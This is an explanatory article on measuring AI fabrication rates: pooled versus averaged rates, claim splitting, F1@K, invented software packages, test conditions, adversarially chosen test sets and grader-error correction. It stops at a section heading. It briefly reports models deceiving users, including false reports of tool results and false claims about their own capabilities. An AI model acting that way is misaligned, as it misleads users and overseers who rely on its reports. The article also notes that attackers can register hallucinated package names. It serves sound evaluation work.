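Suppose a model writes two answers, one with 5 false claims out of 10 and the other with 4 false claims out of 40. The pooled rate is 9 false claims out of 50, or 18%. The average of the two answers' rates, 50% and 10%, is 30%. The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random is false, so long answers count for more. The average gives each answer equal weight, whatever its length, so it is the share of false claims to expect in an answer picked at random.

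The choice can reverse a ranking. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small models to recommend software packages for 4,000 programming tasks, and counted the names that do not exist. (A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry.)

| | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
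|---|---|---|
| Packages named | 9,102 | 60,534 |
| Invented, pooled | 39.2% | 29.7% |
| Invented, average per task | 21.9% | 26.5% |

The DeepSeek model is worse by the pooled rate but better by the average, partly because it named few packages and Djire and colleagues counted a task as 0% when a model named none. Under this rule, a model that left half of the tasks blank would halve its average without becoming more accurate. An average that excluded blank responses, as FActScore's does, would avoid this.

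### One biography split two ways

In this invented example, a model writes, "Elena Marsh was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1902. She taught at Edinburgh from 1930 to 1961 and discovered two mosses." She was really born in 1904 and stopped teaching in 1958, but everything else is true. One tester treats each detail as a separate claim, while another keeps related details together. A cross marks each false claim.

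| Part of the text | One detail per claim | Details kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | She was Scottish. She was a botanist. | She was a Scottish botanist. |
| Birth | She was born in Perth. She was born in 1902. ✗ | She was born in Perth in 1902. ✗ |
| Teaching | She taught at Edinburgh. She started in 1930. She stopped in 1961. ✗ | She taught at Edinburgh from 1930 to 1961. ✗ |
| Discoveries | She discovered two mosses. | She discovered two mosses. |
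| False claims | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The rate doubles, although both testers read the same text and agree on its errors. Halving one rate does not always give the other. If she had never taught at Edinburgh and the rest of the biography were true, the fine split would give 3 false claims out of 8 (37.5%) and the coarse split 1 out of 4 (25%). The response-level rate is the same under both splits, because one response contains a false claim either way.

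### How far splitting rules move real scores

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of splitting text into claims, using 6,000 biographies by 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore from 24% to 35%.

Most of that range comes from one poor splitter, PredPatt, which builds claims from a grammatical analysis of the sentence. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which is unlikely to find support in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-4 under PredPatt, but lower under every other method. Without PredPatt, the average scores all fall between 33% and 35%. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims had the same average, 33.0%. So the number of claims mattered much less than whether the claims reflected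 what the biography said.

The effect was much larger for medical advice. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) used 300 replies that doctors had posted on Reddit and a language model had then rewritten. It split the replies into claims using FActScore's method, VeriScore's method and its own, then had two models check the claims from memory.

| Splitter | Claims per reply | True, according to GPT-4o | True, according to OpenBioLLM |
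|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 84% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 95% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% |

It is hard to believe that 68% of the content of the doctors' replies was false. Replies to patients are full of sympathy, conditions and instructions, and FActScore's splitter turned these into claims too. Annotators who checked three of the replies judged only 14 of the splitter's 75 claims to be valid. GPT-4o marked many of the invalid claims false, while OpenBioLLM, a medical model, accepted most of them. How much a bad splitter distorts the results therefore depends on the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites a related finding that the best size for a claim differs between checkers.

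VeriScore's high score is not fully reliable either. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the 300 replies, and Huang and colleagues left those replies out of its average. A splitter that skips difficult material can make a model look more accurate than it is.

Splitters seem to be more dependable on encyclopedia-style text, such as biographies, than on conversational answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check in which two of its authors compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated its answer, and another 13 were accurate but needed context to be understood. The sample is small, but the result fits what Wanner and colleagues found for the better splitters.

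To make the rate less sensitive to how an answer is split into claims, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger's *TriQua* stores a statement as a core claim with separate qualifiers. One example is the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua counts three units, and only the year would be wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with both methods using the largest Qwen model tested, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is modest, and an error of eight points on a typical biography is still substantial.

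A splitter can also change without the tester intending it. Language models may divide the same text differently on different runs, and a published method may not specify the model's version. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model with fixed rules that start a new claim at punctuation marks and at common words such as "the" and "of". The rules always divide the same text the same way, but the paper used them on answers of about 25 tokens (words or parts of words), so they may not work well on long ones.

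### Longer answers and padding

A model can lower its claim-level rate by adding true claims, without removing any errors. If an answer has five claims and one is false, the rate is 20%. If the model adds ten easy true claims, such as "Paris is in France", one claim in 15 is false and the rate drops to 6.7%. The reader still sees the same error, and the response-level rate does not change.

Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the start, for all three systems. They suggest that models begin with well-documented facts such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. A model that writes more may therefore have a higher claim-level rate because it goes on to harder material. It could lower that rate by stopping sooner, just as it could by declining difficult questions, but it would then leave out true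 information.

SAFE and VeriScore try to correct for this with a score called F1@K, which penalizes answers that contain too little. It combines the share of claims that are supported, P, with the answer's coverage of an expected number of claims, K:

R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set to 10, the answer with 4 true claims out of 5 has P = 0.8 and R = 0.4, for a score of 53%. The padded version has 14 true claims out of 15 and scores 97%. F1@K prevents a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing, but it rewards padding more than the claim-level rate does.

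F1@K can penalize short answers heavily. Bang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims in SAFE's original tests, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the best F1@64, 95.0%, but its score fell to 66.4% when K was raised to 178.

The choice of K also complicates comparisons between releases. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of facts extracted per response across a test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore to compare models, describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower. Under either rule, K depends on which other models are in the test. If a tester adds several models that make many claims per answer and K rises from 10 to 20, the padded answer's score falls from 97% to 80%, though neither the answer nor the verdicts on its claims have changed. Anyone who tracks F1@K over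 time should therefore keep K fixed.

### GPT-5's figures at launch

OpenAI published both a claim-level and a response-level error rate when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. It used a grading model, which agreed with human judges on 75% of claims, to find major and minor errors. The claim-level rate is the share of claims with a major or minor error, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one major error.

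OpenAI also gave the number of correct claims per response, so we can estimate the number of false ones. If a share p of all claims is false and the average response has c correct claims, it has c / (1 − p) claims in total, of which c × p / (1 − p) are false. The last column of the table uses this formula and treats the claim-level rates as pooled.

| Model | Claims that are false | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response | False claims per response |
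|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| Reduction | 26% | 44% | 13% | 38% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| Reduction | 65% | 78% | 6% | 70% |

OpenAI could correctly have announced that gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, reduced false claims by 26%, 38% or 44%, depending on the unit. The reduction per response is larger than the reduction per claim because gpt-5-main made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with GPT-4o's 7.8. Some of the improvement that users noticed would have come from shorter answers, which also contained 13% fewer correct claims.

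For gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level and response-level rates are almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. This is unusual. In a note to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the company explained that claim-level rates are normally far lower than response-level rates, because most responses contain many claims. If each claim has the same chance p of being false, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one false claim is

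1 − (1 − p)^n

For gpt-5-main, with p = 0.096 and n = 6.5, this gives about 48%, and for GPT-4o it gives 66%. The published response-level rates are 11.6% and 20.6%, less than a third of these predictions.

The main explanation is probably the threshold for counting an error. If errors were independent, a response-level rate of 11.6% would mean that about 1.9% of gpt-5-main's claims had a major error, which is roughly one in five of its false claims. That share seems plausible for a grader that also records minor errors.

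Errors also tend to cluster in the same answers. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, career and awards wrong in one answer, while its other answers may contain no errors. This lowers the response-level rate because the same number of false claims affects fewer responses. But clustering cannot explain the whole gap. If only 11.6% of gpt-5-main's responses had contained any error, those responses would have needed to average more than five false claims each to account for all the false claims, but the average response contained only 6.5 claims in total.

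Variation in length has a smaller effect in the same direction. If half of gpt-5-main's responses had 1 claim and half had 12, the formula would predict that 40% of responses contain an error, compared with 48% if all had the average number of claims.

The 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking counts only responses with at least one major error, so the other 95% may still contain minor ones. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses with any error, major or minor. If errors were independent, that share would be about 29%, but it would be lower if errors clustered in the same responses.

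The same reasoning helps explain why gpt-5-main's response-level rate fell by 44%. If errors were independent and the share of false claims that were major had stayed at GPT-4o's level, the lower claim-level rate and shorter answers would have reduced the response-level rate from 20.6% to about 13%. The published rate of 11.6% is a little lower, which suggests that gpt-5-main's errors were also less often major or more clustered, though these figures aren't enough to tell which.

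### Invented software packages

Package names are easier to count than most claims, because a tester can look each one up in a public registry. They also matter for security, because if a model keeps recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code for programmers to install.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues carried out the original large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

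Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study on five newer models. He gave each model the original prompts, about 40,000 programming questions in Python and JavaScript, and collected 199,840 responses in April 2026. Software then extracted the package names from installation commands and import statements. In November, he looked up the names in the live registries, using two methods for each registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if the package did not exist when the model produced it.

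Churilov published two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of package mentions that are invented, and it corresponds to the claim-level rate. The generation-level rate is the share of all responses that contain at least one invented package, and it corresponds to the response-level rate. The last column below divides the generation-level rate by the share of prompts the model did not refuse.

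| Model | Mention-level rate | Generation-level rate | Refusals | Generation-level rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest fabrication rate per package mention and the lowest per response. For almost a third of the prompts, it refused or returned no usable code. These responses name no packages, so they don't affect the rate per mention, but they enlarge the denominator of the rate per response, which lowers it. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.4-mini has the third-lowest rate per response.

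The rest of the difference between the rankings comes from how many packages the models name. Churilov's counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 named about 1.1 packages per usable response and DeepSeek V3.2 about 0.7. Each package Sonnet named was less likely to be invented, but it named more of them, so a larger share of its usable responses contained an invented package. Many responses named no package, which is also why the generation-level rates are lower than the mention-level rates. The formula for independent errors would suggest the reverse for long answers.

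A programmer deciding whether to install a suggested package needs the mention-level rate, while a company estimating how many of its coding requests will produce an invented package needs the generation-level rate and the number of refusals. Neither rate shows how GPT-5.4-mini would have done on the prompts it refused. Churilov ran the model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and acknowledges that the prompts it answered may not be typical.

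Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as reliable as the commercial models of 2024, since all five fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the old average of 5.2%. But he also changed the rule for what counts as invented, which weakens the comparison. Earlier versions of his paper used the original study's package lists and gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% for the same models, with four of the five above the old average. The new rule lowered every rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions previously counted as invented, mostly because correct code had imported a real package under a name different from its registry name. The new rule is clearly better, but it might also lower the original study's rates, so the newer models could be slightly worse than their predecessors.

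Other studies define hallucinated packages differently. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a real package as a hallucination if someone registered it after the model's training data ended. Djire and colleagues found that earlier tests had wrongly counted modules that come with the programming language as hallucinations, since no registry lists them. In their own data, this mistake would have raised the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3% under standard settings. Churilov checked for the same mistake and found no such modules among his candidates, so the correction did not change his results.

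### Rules for comparing releases

A tester comparing two releases should split both models' answers with the same splitter, which means the same model version, instructions and examples. If the splitter has to change, the tester should also run the new one on the old model's stored answers. Checking a sample of claims against the original text also helps. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that the splitter's errors do not count against the model.

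Testers should publish every rate with the average response length and the number of claims per response. They should also report how many claims they dropped as uncheckable, how many responses contained no claims and how many prompts the model refused. Readers can then tell whether a lower rate might come from padding, shorter answers or refusals. For a claim-level rate, testers should also state whether they pooled the claims from all responses or calculated a rate for each response and averaged those rates.

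The claim-level and response-level rates belong in the same table. If the claim-level rate falls while the response-level rate stays the same, the model may be adding true statements around the same errors. If the response-level rate falls but the claim-level rate does not, the answers may be shorter, or the errors may be less serious or concentrated in fewer answers.

The threshold for a major error needs a written definition, with examples, that stays the same from one release to the next. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI counted responses with a major error. Four months later, its GPT-5.2 announcement gave the share of answers "without errors" and did not mention severity, so readers cannot join the two sets of figures into one series. OpenAI would have avoided the problem by publishing the response-level rate for any error alongside the rate for major errors.

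## Choosing the questions and the test conditions

Even with a clear unit and denominator, a fabrication rate applies only to the questions tested and the conditions under which the model answered them. Changing either can raise the same model's rate from a few percent to more than half.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how wide the range can be.

| Test | Rate | What the rate counts |
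|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, original questions | 51% | Wrong answers, out of the questions the model did not get fully right |
| AA-Omniscience, original questions | about 19% | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | 4.2% | Unclear; possibly false claims about the model's own abilities |

The first two rates come from the same test. Artificial Analysis published the 51%. The 19% can be calculated from that figure and the model's net score, which Artificial Analysis reported as 43 or 44 depending on the setting. The questions are difficult, and the model had to answer them from memory.

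The 4.2% comes from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists this benchmark among its alignment tests, next to tests of whether a model respects restrictions. OpenAI also reports there that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. The benchmark scores differ by nearly the same factor, 2.9, so the benchmark may well count such statements, for example an offer to send an email when the model has no email tool. If so, the 4.2% has little to do with how often Astra gets facts wrong.

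### Difficulty and topic

The simplest reason for rates to differ between tests is a different mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. Its rate is 12% on a test where 20% of the questions are hard, and 33% on a test where 80% are hard.

The mix of questions can also change the gap between two models. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, using a measure of each page's importance as a guide to how often its contents appear in training data. GPT-4o fabricated more on the obscure pages than on the well-known ones. Llama 3.1 405B had roughly the same attempted-question rate at every level, and it got more questions right as they became easier. A test with more obscure questions would therefore make GPT-4o look worse relative to Llama. For their long-answer task, Bang and colleagues used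 only the five easier levels, because models would otherwise have declined too many prompts. This may be another reason GPT-4o did so much better on that task than on the short questions.

Tests that supply a document usually give lower rates than tests of memory, because the document contains the answer. o3's rates of 6.8% on Vectara's news summaries and 51% on SimpleQA fit this pattern.

### Browsing

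The 33% fabrication rate for o3 that made headlines in April 2025 came from tests without web access. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave results for the same model with browsing switched on.

| o3's results | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 33% | 2.4% |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 59% | 96.6% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 51% | 4.6% |

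Browsing cut the PersonQA rate to about a fourteenth and the SimpleQA rate to about an eleventh. Without browsing, the tests measure what the model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't, but with browsing they mostly measure whether it can find a fact and copy it correctly. Both tests ask for facts that are easy to look up, so the improvement would probably be smaller for questions that no web page answers directly.

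Comparisons between releases have to keep the browsing setting fixed. The July card introduced ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, and OpenAI correctly compared it with o3 with browsing. The error rate rose from 2.4% to 4.3% on PersonQA and from 4.6% to 7.9% on SimpleQA. Comparing the agent with o3 without browsing, which had a PersonQA rate of 33%, would have suggested a nearly eightfold improvement. Some of the agent's SimpleQA errors may not be errors, because OpenAI found cases in which its more thorough research exposed possible mistakes in the answer key. Such mistakes make up a larger share of the measured errors when a model gets nearly everything else right.

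The rate with browsing is the better guide for people who use a chatbot with search, while a company that runs a model without search needs the rate without browsing. If a developer publishes both, readers can also see whether an improvement came from the model or from the search tool.

### Prompt wording

Instructions about the form of an answer can affect whether a model abstains. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about images, and counted how often GPT-5.2 answered anyway (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", while others were more lenient.

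| Output rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% | 2.6 |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% | 1.6 |

OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the strict rules. A model told to output only an integer cannot point out that the image is missing without breaking the rule, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule. The gap between the models is about 55 percentage points under strict rules and 20 under lenient ones, so the strict rules account for roughly 35 points. The other 20 look like a real regression on this task.

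The strict rules had almost no effect on GPT-5.1, so the same prompt can affect models differently. A tester using only strict prompts would have reported a much larger regression than one using only lenient prompts. It is safer to run several wordings and publish the rate for each. Testers can also specify in the prompt how the model may abstain. Vectara, for example, gives the model an exact sentence to use when it cannot summarize a text.

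Neither row describes ordinary use. OpenAI also monitored real conversations from a pre-release trial and classified 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. That category includes invented facts and citations, but also other deception, such as false reports of what a tool returned. On a sample of typical prompts with browsing enabled, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were false in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. A user who forgets to attach a chart may well encounter the regression, but most users would not notice it.

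### Reasoning effort

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Changing it among the higher levels seems to make little difference to fabrication. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort levels, and the model answered 12% or 13% of all questions falsely at each. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. A one-point difference can still decide a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 43, so GPT-6 Astra leads it at high effort but ties with it at the next level.

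Differences between models may be larger at low reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes fewer factual errors than Sol, and that the improvement is particularly large at very low reasoning settings. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the reasoning setting at which the tester runs both models.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives each model's best score across all effort levels. A customer who uses a different level may get worse results. Picking the best of several runs also favors lucky scores. Suppose a model's true rate is 4.2% at each of five effort levels and the test has 500 questions. Each measured rate would typically differ from the true rate by about 0.9 points by chance, and the lowest of the five would average about 3.2%.

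Such figures can be unstable, as they were when Astra was launched. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. Astra's rate on the internal benchmark was 4.2% in the first copies, then 2%, and by the next evening 4.2% again. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run.

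A difference of a few points is large when rates are this low. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first pair of figures and 4.7 times in the second. OpenAI probably had two sets of results from different set-ups and switched between them. Chance is a less likely explanation, because both models' rates fell by similar amounts and then returned to exactly their earlier values. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how much the rate would vary by chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, said that developers who revise a score should report what changed in the test. Reporting this would take them very little effort.

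### Vectara's larger set of articles

Vectara's leaderboard is an example of a tester replacing the questions altogether. The company asks models to summarize articles. A grading model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published figure is a response-level rate that excludes articles the model declined to summarize. Vectara separately reports the share of articles the model did summarize.

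The original test had 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from the CNN/Daily Mail Corpus, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. By August 2025 it had become too easy for the best models. A copy of the leaderboard from that month on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the top model with a hallucination rate of 0.6% and the next with 0.7%, or about six and seven bad summaries out of 1,000. Vectara wrote that models had clustered at the top and that the test no longer separated them well.

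In late 2025, Vectara introduced a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are what it calls high-complexity texts, such as a passage from a technical manual on how a chip's pins determine its boot order. Vectara also changed the prompt, which now forbids the model to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length.

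The new rates were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara had expected the increase. It found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles.

Part of the increase may come from the length of the summaries, because a longer article allows a longer summary with more claims. If each claim had a 0.5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a summary with 5 claims would contain an error 2.5% of the time and one with 30 claims 14% of the time.

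Rates from the old and new articles are not comparable, so o3's 6.8% on the old test and GPT-5's rate of more than 10% on the new one are no evidence that OpenAI's models got worse. Vectara had also replaced its grader once while it was still using the old articles. It retested many of the older models on the new articles, so readers can compare those models with newer ones there.

The larger set gives more precise estimates. For a model with a true rate of 3.3%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points with 7,700 articles, compared with 1.1 points with 1,000. The models' rates are also further apart, so the new leaderboard is much better at ranking them, but the change ended the old series.

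### Test sets built from an earlier model's failures

Developers often collect prompts that an existing model answered badly and use them to test its successor. This can make the successor look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each answer the same 10,000 prompts and each makes errors on 1,000 of them, with 400 of those prompts in common. Both models have an error rate of 10%, but if only the 1,000 prompts that the old model got wrong are counted, the old model's rate is 100% and the new model's is 40%.

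| Prompts in the test | Number | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| The old model's failures | 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
| The new model's failures | 1,000 | 40% | 100% |
| Failures of either model | 1,600 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The two models are equally reliable overall, but when they are tested only on prompts the old model failed, the new one seems to have eliminated 60% of the errors. That test omits the 600 prompts on which only the new model fails, and including them would cancel the apparent gain.

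The same selection can hide a regression. If the old model fabricates on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts and the new model on 1,200, the new model fabricates 20% more often. But if both models fabricate on 480 of the same prompts, a test limited to the old model's failures shows the rate falling from 100% to 48%.

The old model's rate is 100% when the tester counts its original responses. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the old model would get some of these prompts right on a second attempt. If it repeated 700 of its 1,000 errors, the comparison would be 70% against 40%. Running the old model again therefore reduces the bias but does not remove it.

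*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports this effect in tests that researchers had made harder by using a chosen model to filter the questions. All models did worse on the filtered tests, but those built on the same base model as the filter lost disproportionately. They also dropped several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Today's models are far more capable, but the bias comes from how the questions were selected, so it should still apply.

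The effect is not always large. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used several models to filter its questions and raised the concern that this would favour related models. It compared the average scores of 15 related models with those of three unrelated ones on each of 2,345 questions, and found them broadly similar. Two families did score higher, which the paper attributes to strong safety training. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot rule out that the filtering helped them. Testers of fabrication could run the same check with little extra work.

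OpenAI's main factuality test for Astra is of this type. The company took ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors and removed identifying details. It then measured how often new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the one the user had flagged. OpenAI warns against reading the results as production rates, because the conversations are "especially hallucination-prone" and the error rates should be much higher than in normal use.

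This caveat is correct, but it covers only the level of the rates, not the comparison between models. OpenAI acknowledges the comparison problem elsewhere in the same card, in a test of whether models resist attempts to bypass their safety rules. Attacking models had written that test's prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI describes the earlier models' lower scores as "expected". The same reasoning applies to the flagged conversations.

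How far this applies depends on which models produced the conversations. If many came from Sol, Sol is at a direct disadvantage against Astra. If they all came from older models, neither is at a direct disadvantage, though Sol may still share more of those models' errors because it is more closely related to them. OpenAI says only that the conversations come from "prior models". This test probably overstates Astra's improvement over Sol, though Astra may still be more accurate.

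There is still a good case for such sets. The questions come from real users, and the errors were noticeable enough for someone to report them. A test also needs far fewer prompts if they are hard. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one fifth in the error rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8%, as might occur on ordinary prompts, takes about 35,000 prompts per model, while detecting a fall from 40% to 32% on hard ones takes about 560. A set of known failures is also the natural way to check whether a developer has fixed them, as the second of OpenAI's two measures does.

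A fair comparison between releases needs a different selection of prompts, and the simplest is a fresh random sample, chosen without looking at how any model answered them. Such a sample favours neither model, though it needs to be large. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real conversations.

The other option is to run both models on the same large sample and keep every prompt on which at least one failed. In the first example, this gives both models a rate of 62.5%. In the second, where the new model fabricates 20% more often, 1,720 prompts remain, and the rates are 58% for the old model and 70% for the new one. The new model's rate is still 1.2 times the old one's, as in the full sample, because the set contains every error that either model made.

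User flags are harder to balance this way because few people have used the new model before a launch. A developer could collect flags for both models during a trial and include equal numbers of conversations with each. Even then, the set would miss false statements that no user recognized as false, and these may do the most harm.

### Contamination and dated facts

A test also becomes less useful when its questions and answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. A model can then repeat the expected answer from memory without being more reliable in general. An old test is more likely to be in a newer model's training data, so contamination tends to exaggerate progress. Bang and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of truthfulness, was contaminated and that some of its reference answers were wrong.

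Their remedy was to have a model write 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation. Across three such sets, the rates had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. A difference of one or two points between releases may therefore come from the questions, unless both models answer the same set.

Another remedy is to keep some questions private. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions in AA-Omniscience and withholds the rest. If models had learned the public questions, they should score higher on those than on the private ones. In October 2026, the 86 models it compared scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. This is strong evidence that publication has not inflated the scores so far.

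Browsing also creates a risk that the model will find the benchmark's answers online. When OpenAI ran one of its biology tests on GPT-5.2 with browsing, it excluded results from a list of blocked websites. The same precaution makes sense for a factuality test whose answers are public.

Facts that change can cause the opposite error, making a newer model look worse. If a tester wrote a question in early 2024 asking which city last hosted the Summer Olympics, the reference answer would be Tokyo, and a newer model that correctly answered Paris would be marked wrong. Testers can prevent this by putting a date in the question, such as "as of January 2024". If they update the answer key instead, they need to regrade the older model's answers with the new key.

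## Correcting for errors in grading

Graders pass some false claims and flag some true ones. When fabrications are rare, the true claims a grader wrongly flags can outnumber the fabrications it catches. A tester who knows how often the grader makes each kind of error can estimate the true fabrication rate with a short formula, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample of human-checked claims used to measure those errors.

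### Sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists describe a diagnostic test by two numbers, which also work for a grader. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of false claims that the grader flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of true claims that it passes. If p is the true fabrication rate, the grader correctly flags p × Se of all claims and wrongly flags (1 − p)(1 − Sp) of them. The observed rate q is the sum:

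q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

In the invented example below, each model makes 4,000 claims. Grader 1 has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and grader 2 has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99.

| Model | Grader | False claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | 200 (5%) | 160 | 190 | 8.75% |
| Newer | 1 | 100 (2.5%) | 80 | 195 | 6.9% |
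| Older | 2 | 200 (5%) | 190 | 38 | 5.7% |
| Newer | 2 | 100 (2.5%) | 95 | 39 | 3.35% |

The newer model makes half as many false claims as the older one, but its measured rate under grader 1 is only 21% lower. Switching from grader 1 to grader 2 lowers the older model's measured rate by 35%, even though its answers are the same. A tester who used grader 1 for the older model and grader 2 for the newer one would report a 62% fall, from 8.75% to 3.35%.

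Switching to a better grader can also hide a regression. If the newer model's true rate had risen to 7.5%, grader 2 would have measured 8.05%, still below the 8.75% published for the older model.

### Why false alarms dominate

In the first row of the table, 190 of the 350 flagged claims are true. Grader 1 wrongly flags only 5% of true claims, but there are 19 true claims for every false one. Even a model that never fabricated would get a measured fabrication rate of 5%, so progress looks smaller and smaller as models improve.

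At low fabrication rates, specificity therefore matters much more than sensitivity. If grader 1 caught every false claim, the older model's observed rate would rise from 8.75% to 9.75%. If the grader instead never flagged a true claim, the rate would drop to 4%.

When fabrications are common, missed ones outnumber false alarms and the observed rate is too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when

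p = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

which is 20% for grader 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold for accuracy scores. They define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so anyone who uses their formulas for fabrications has to swap the two terms.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives

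p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. For the older model under grader 1, the correction gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%. It also recovers the true rates in the other three rows.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates false claims from true ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags true and false claims at the same rate. The observed difference between two models' rates is J times the true difference, so grader 1, with a J of 0.75, shrinks the gap of 2.5 points to 1.9.

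### Graders compared with people

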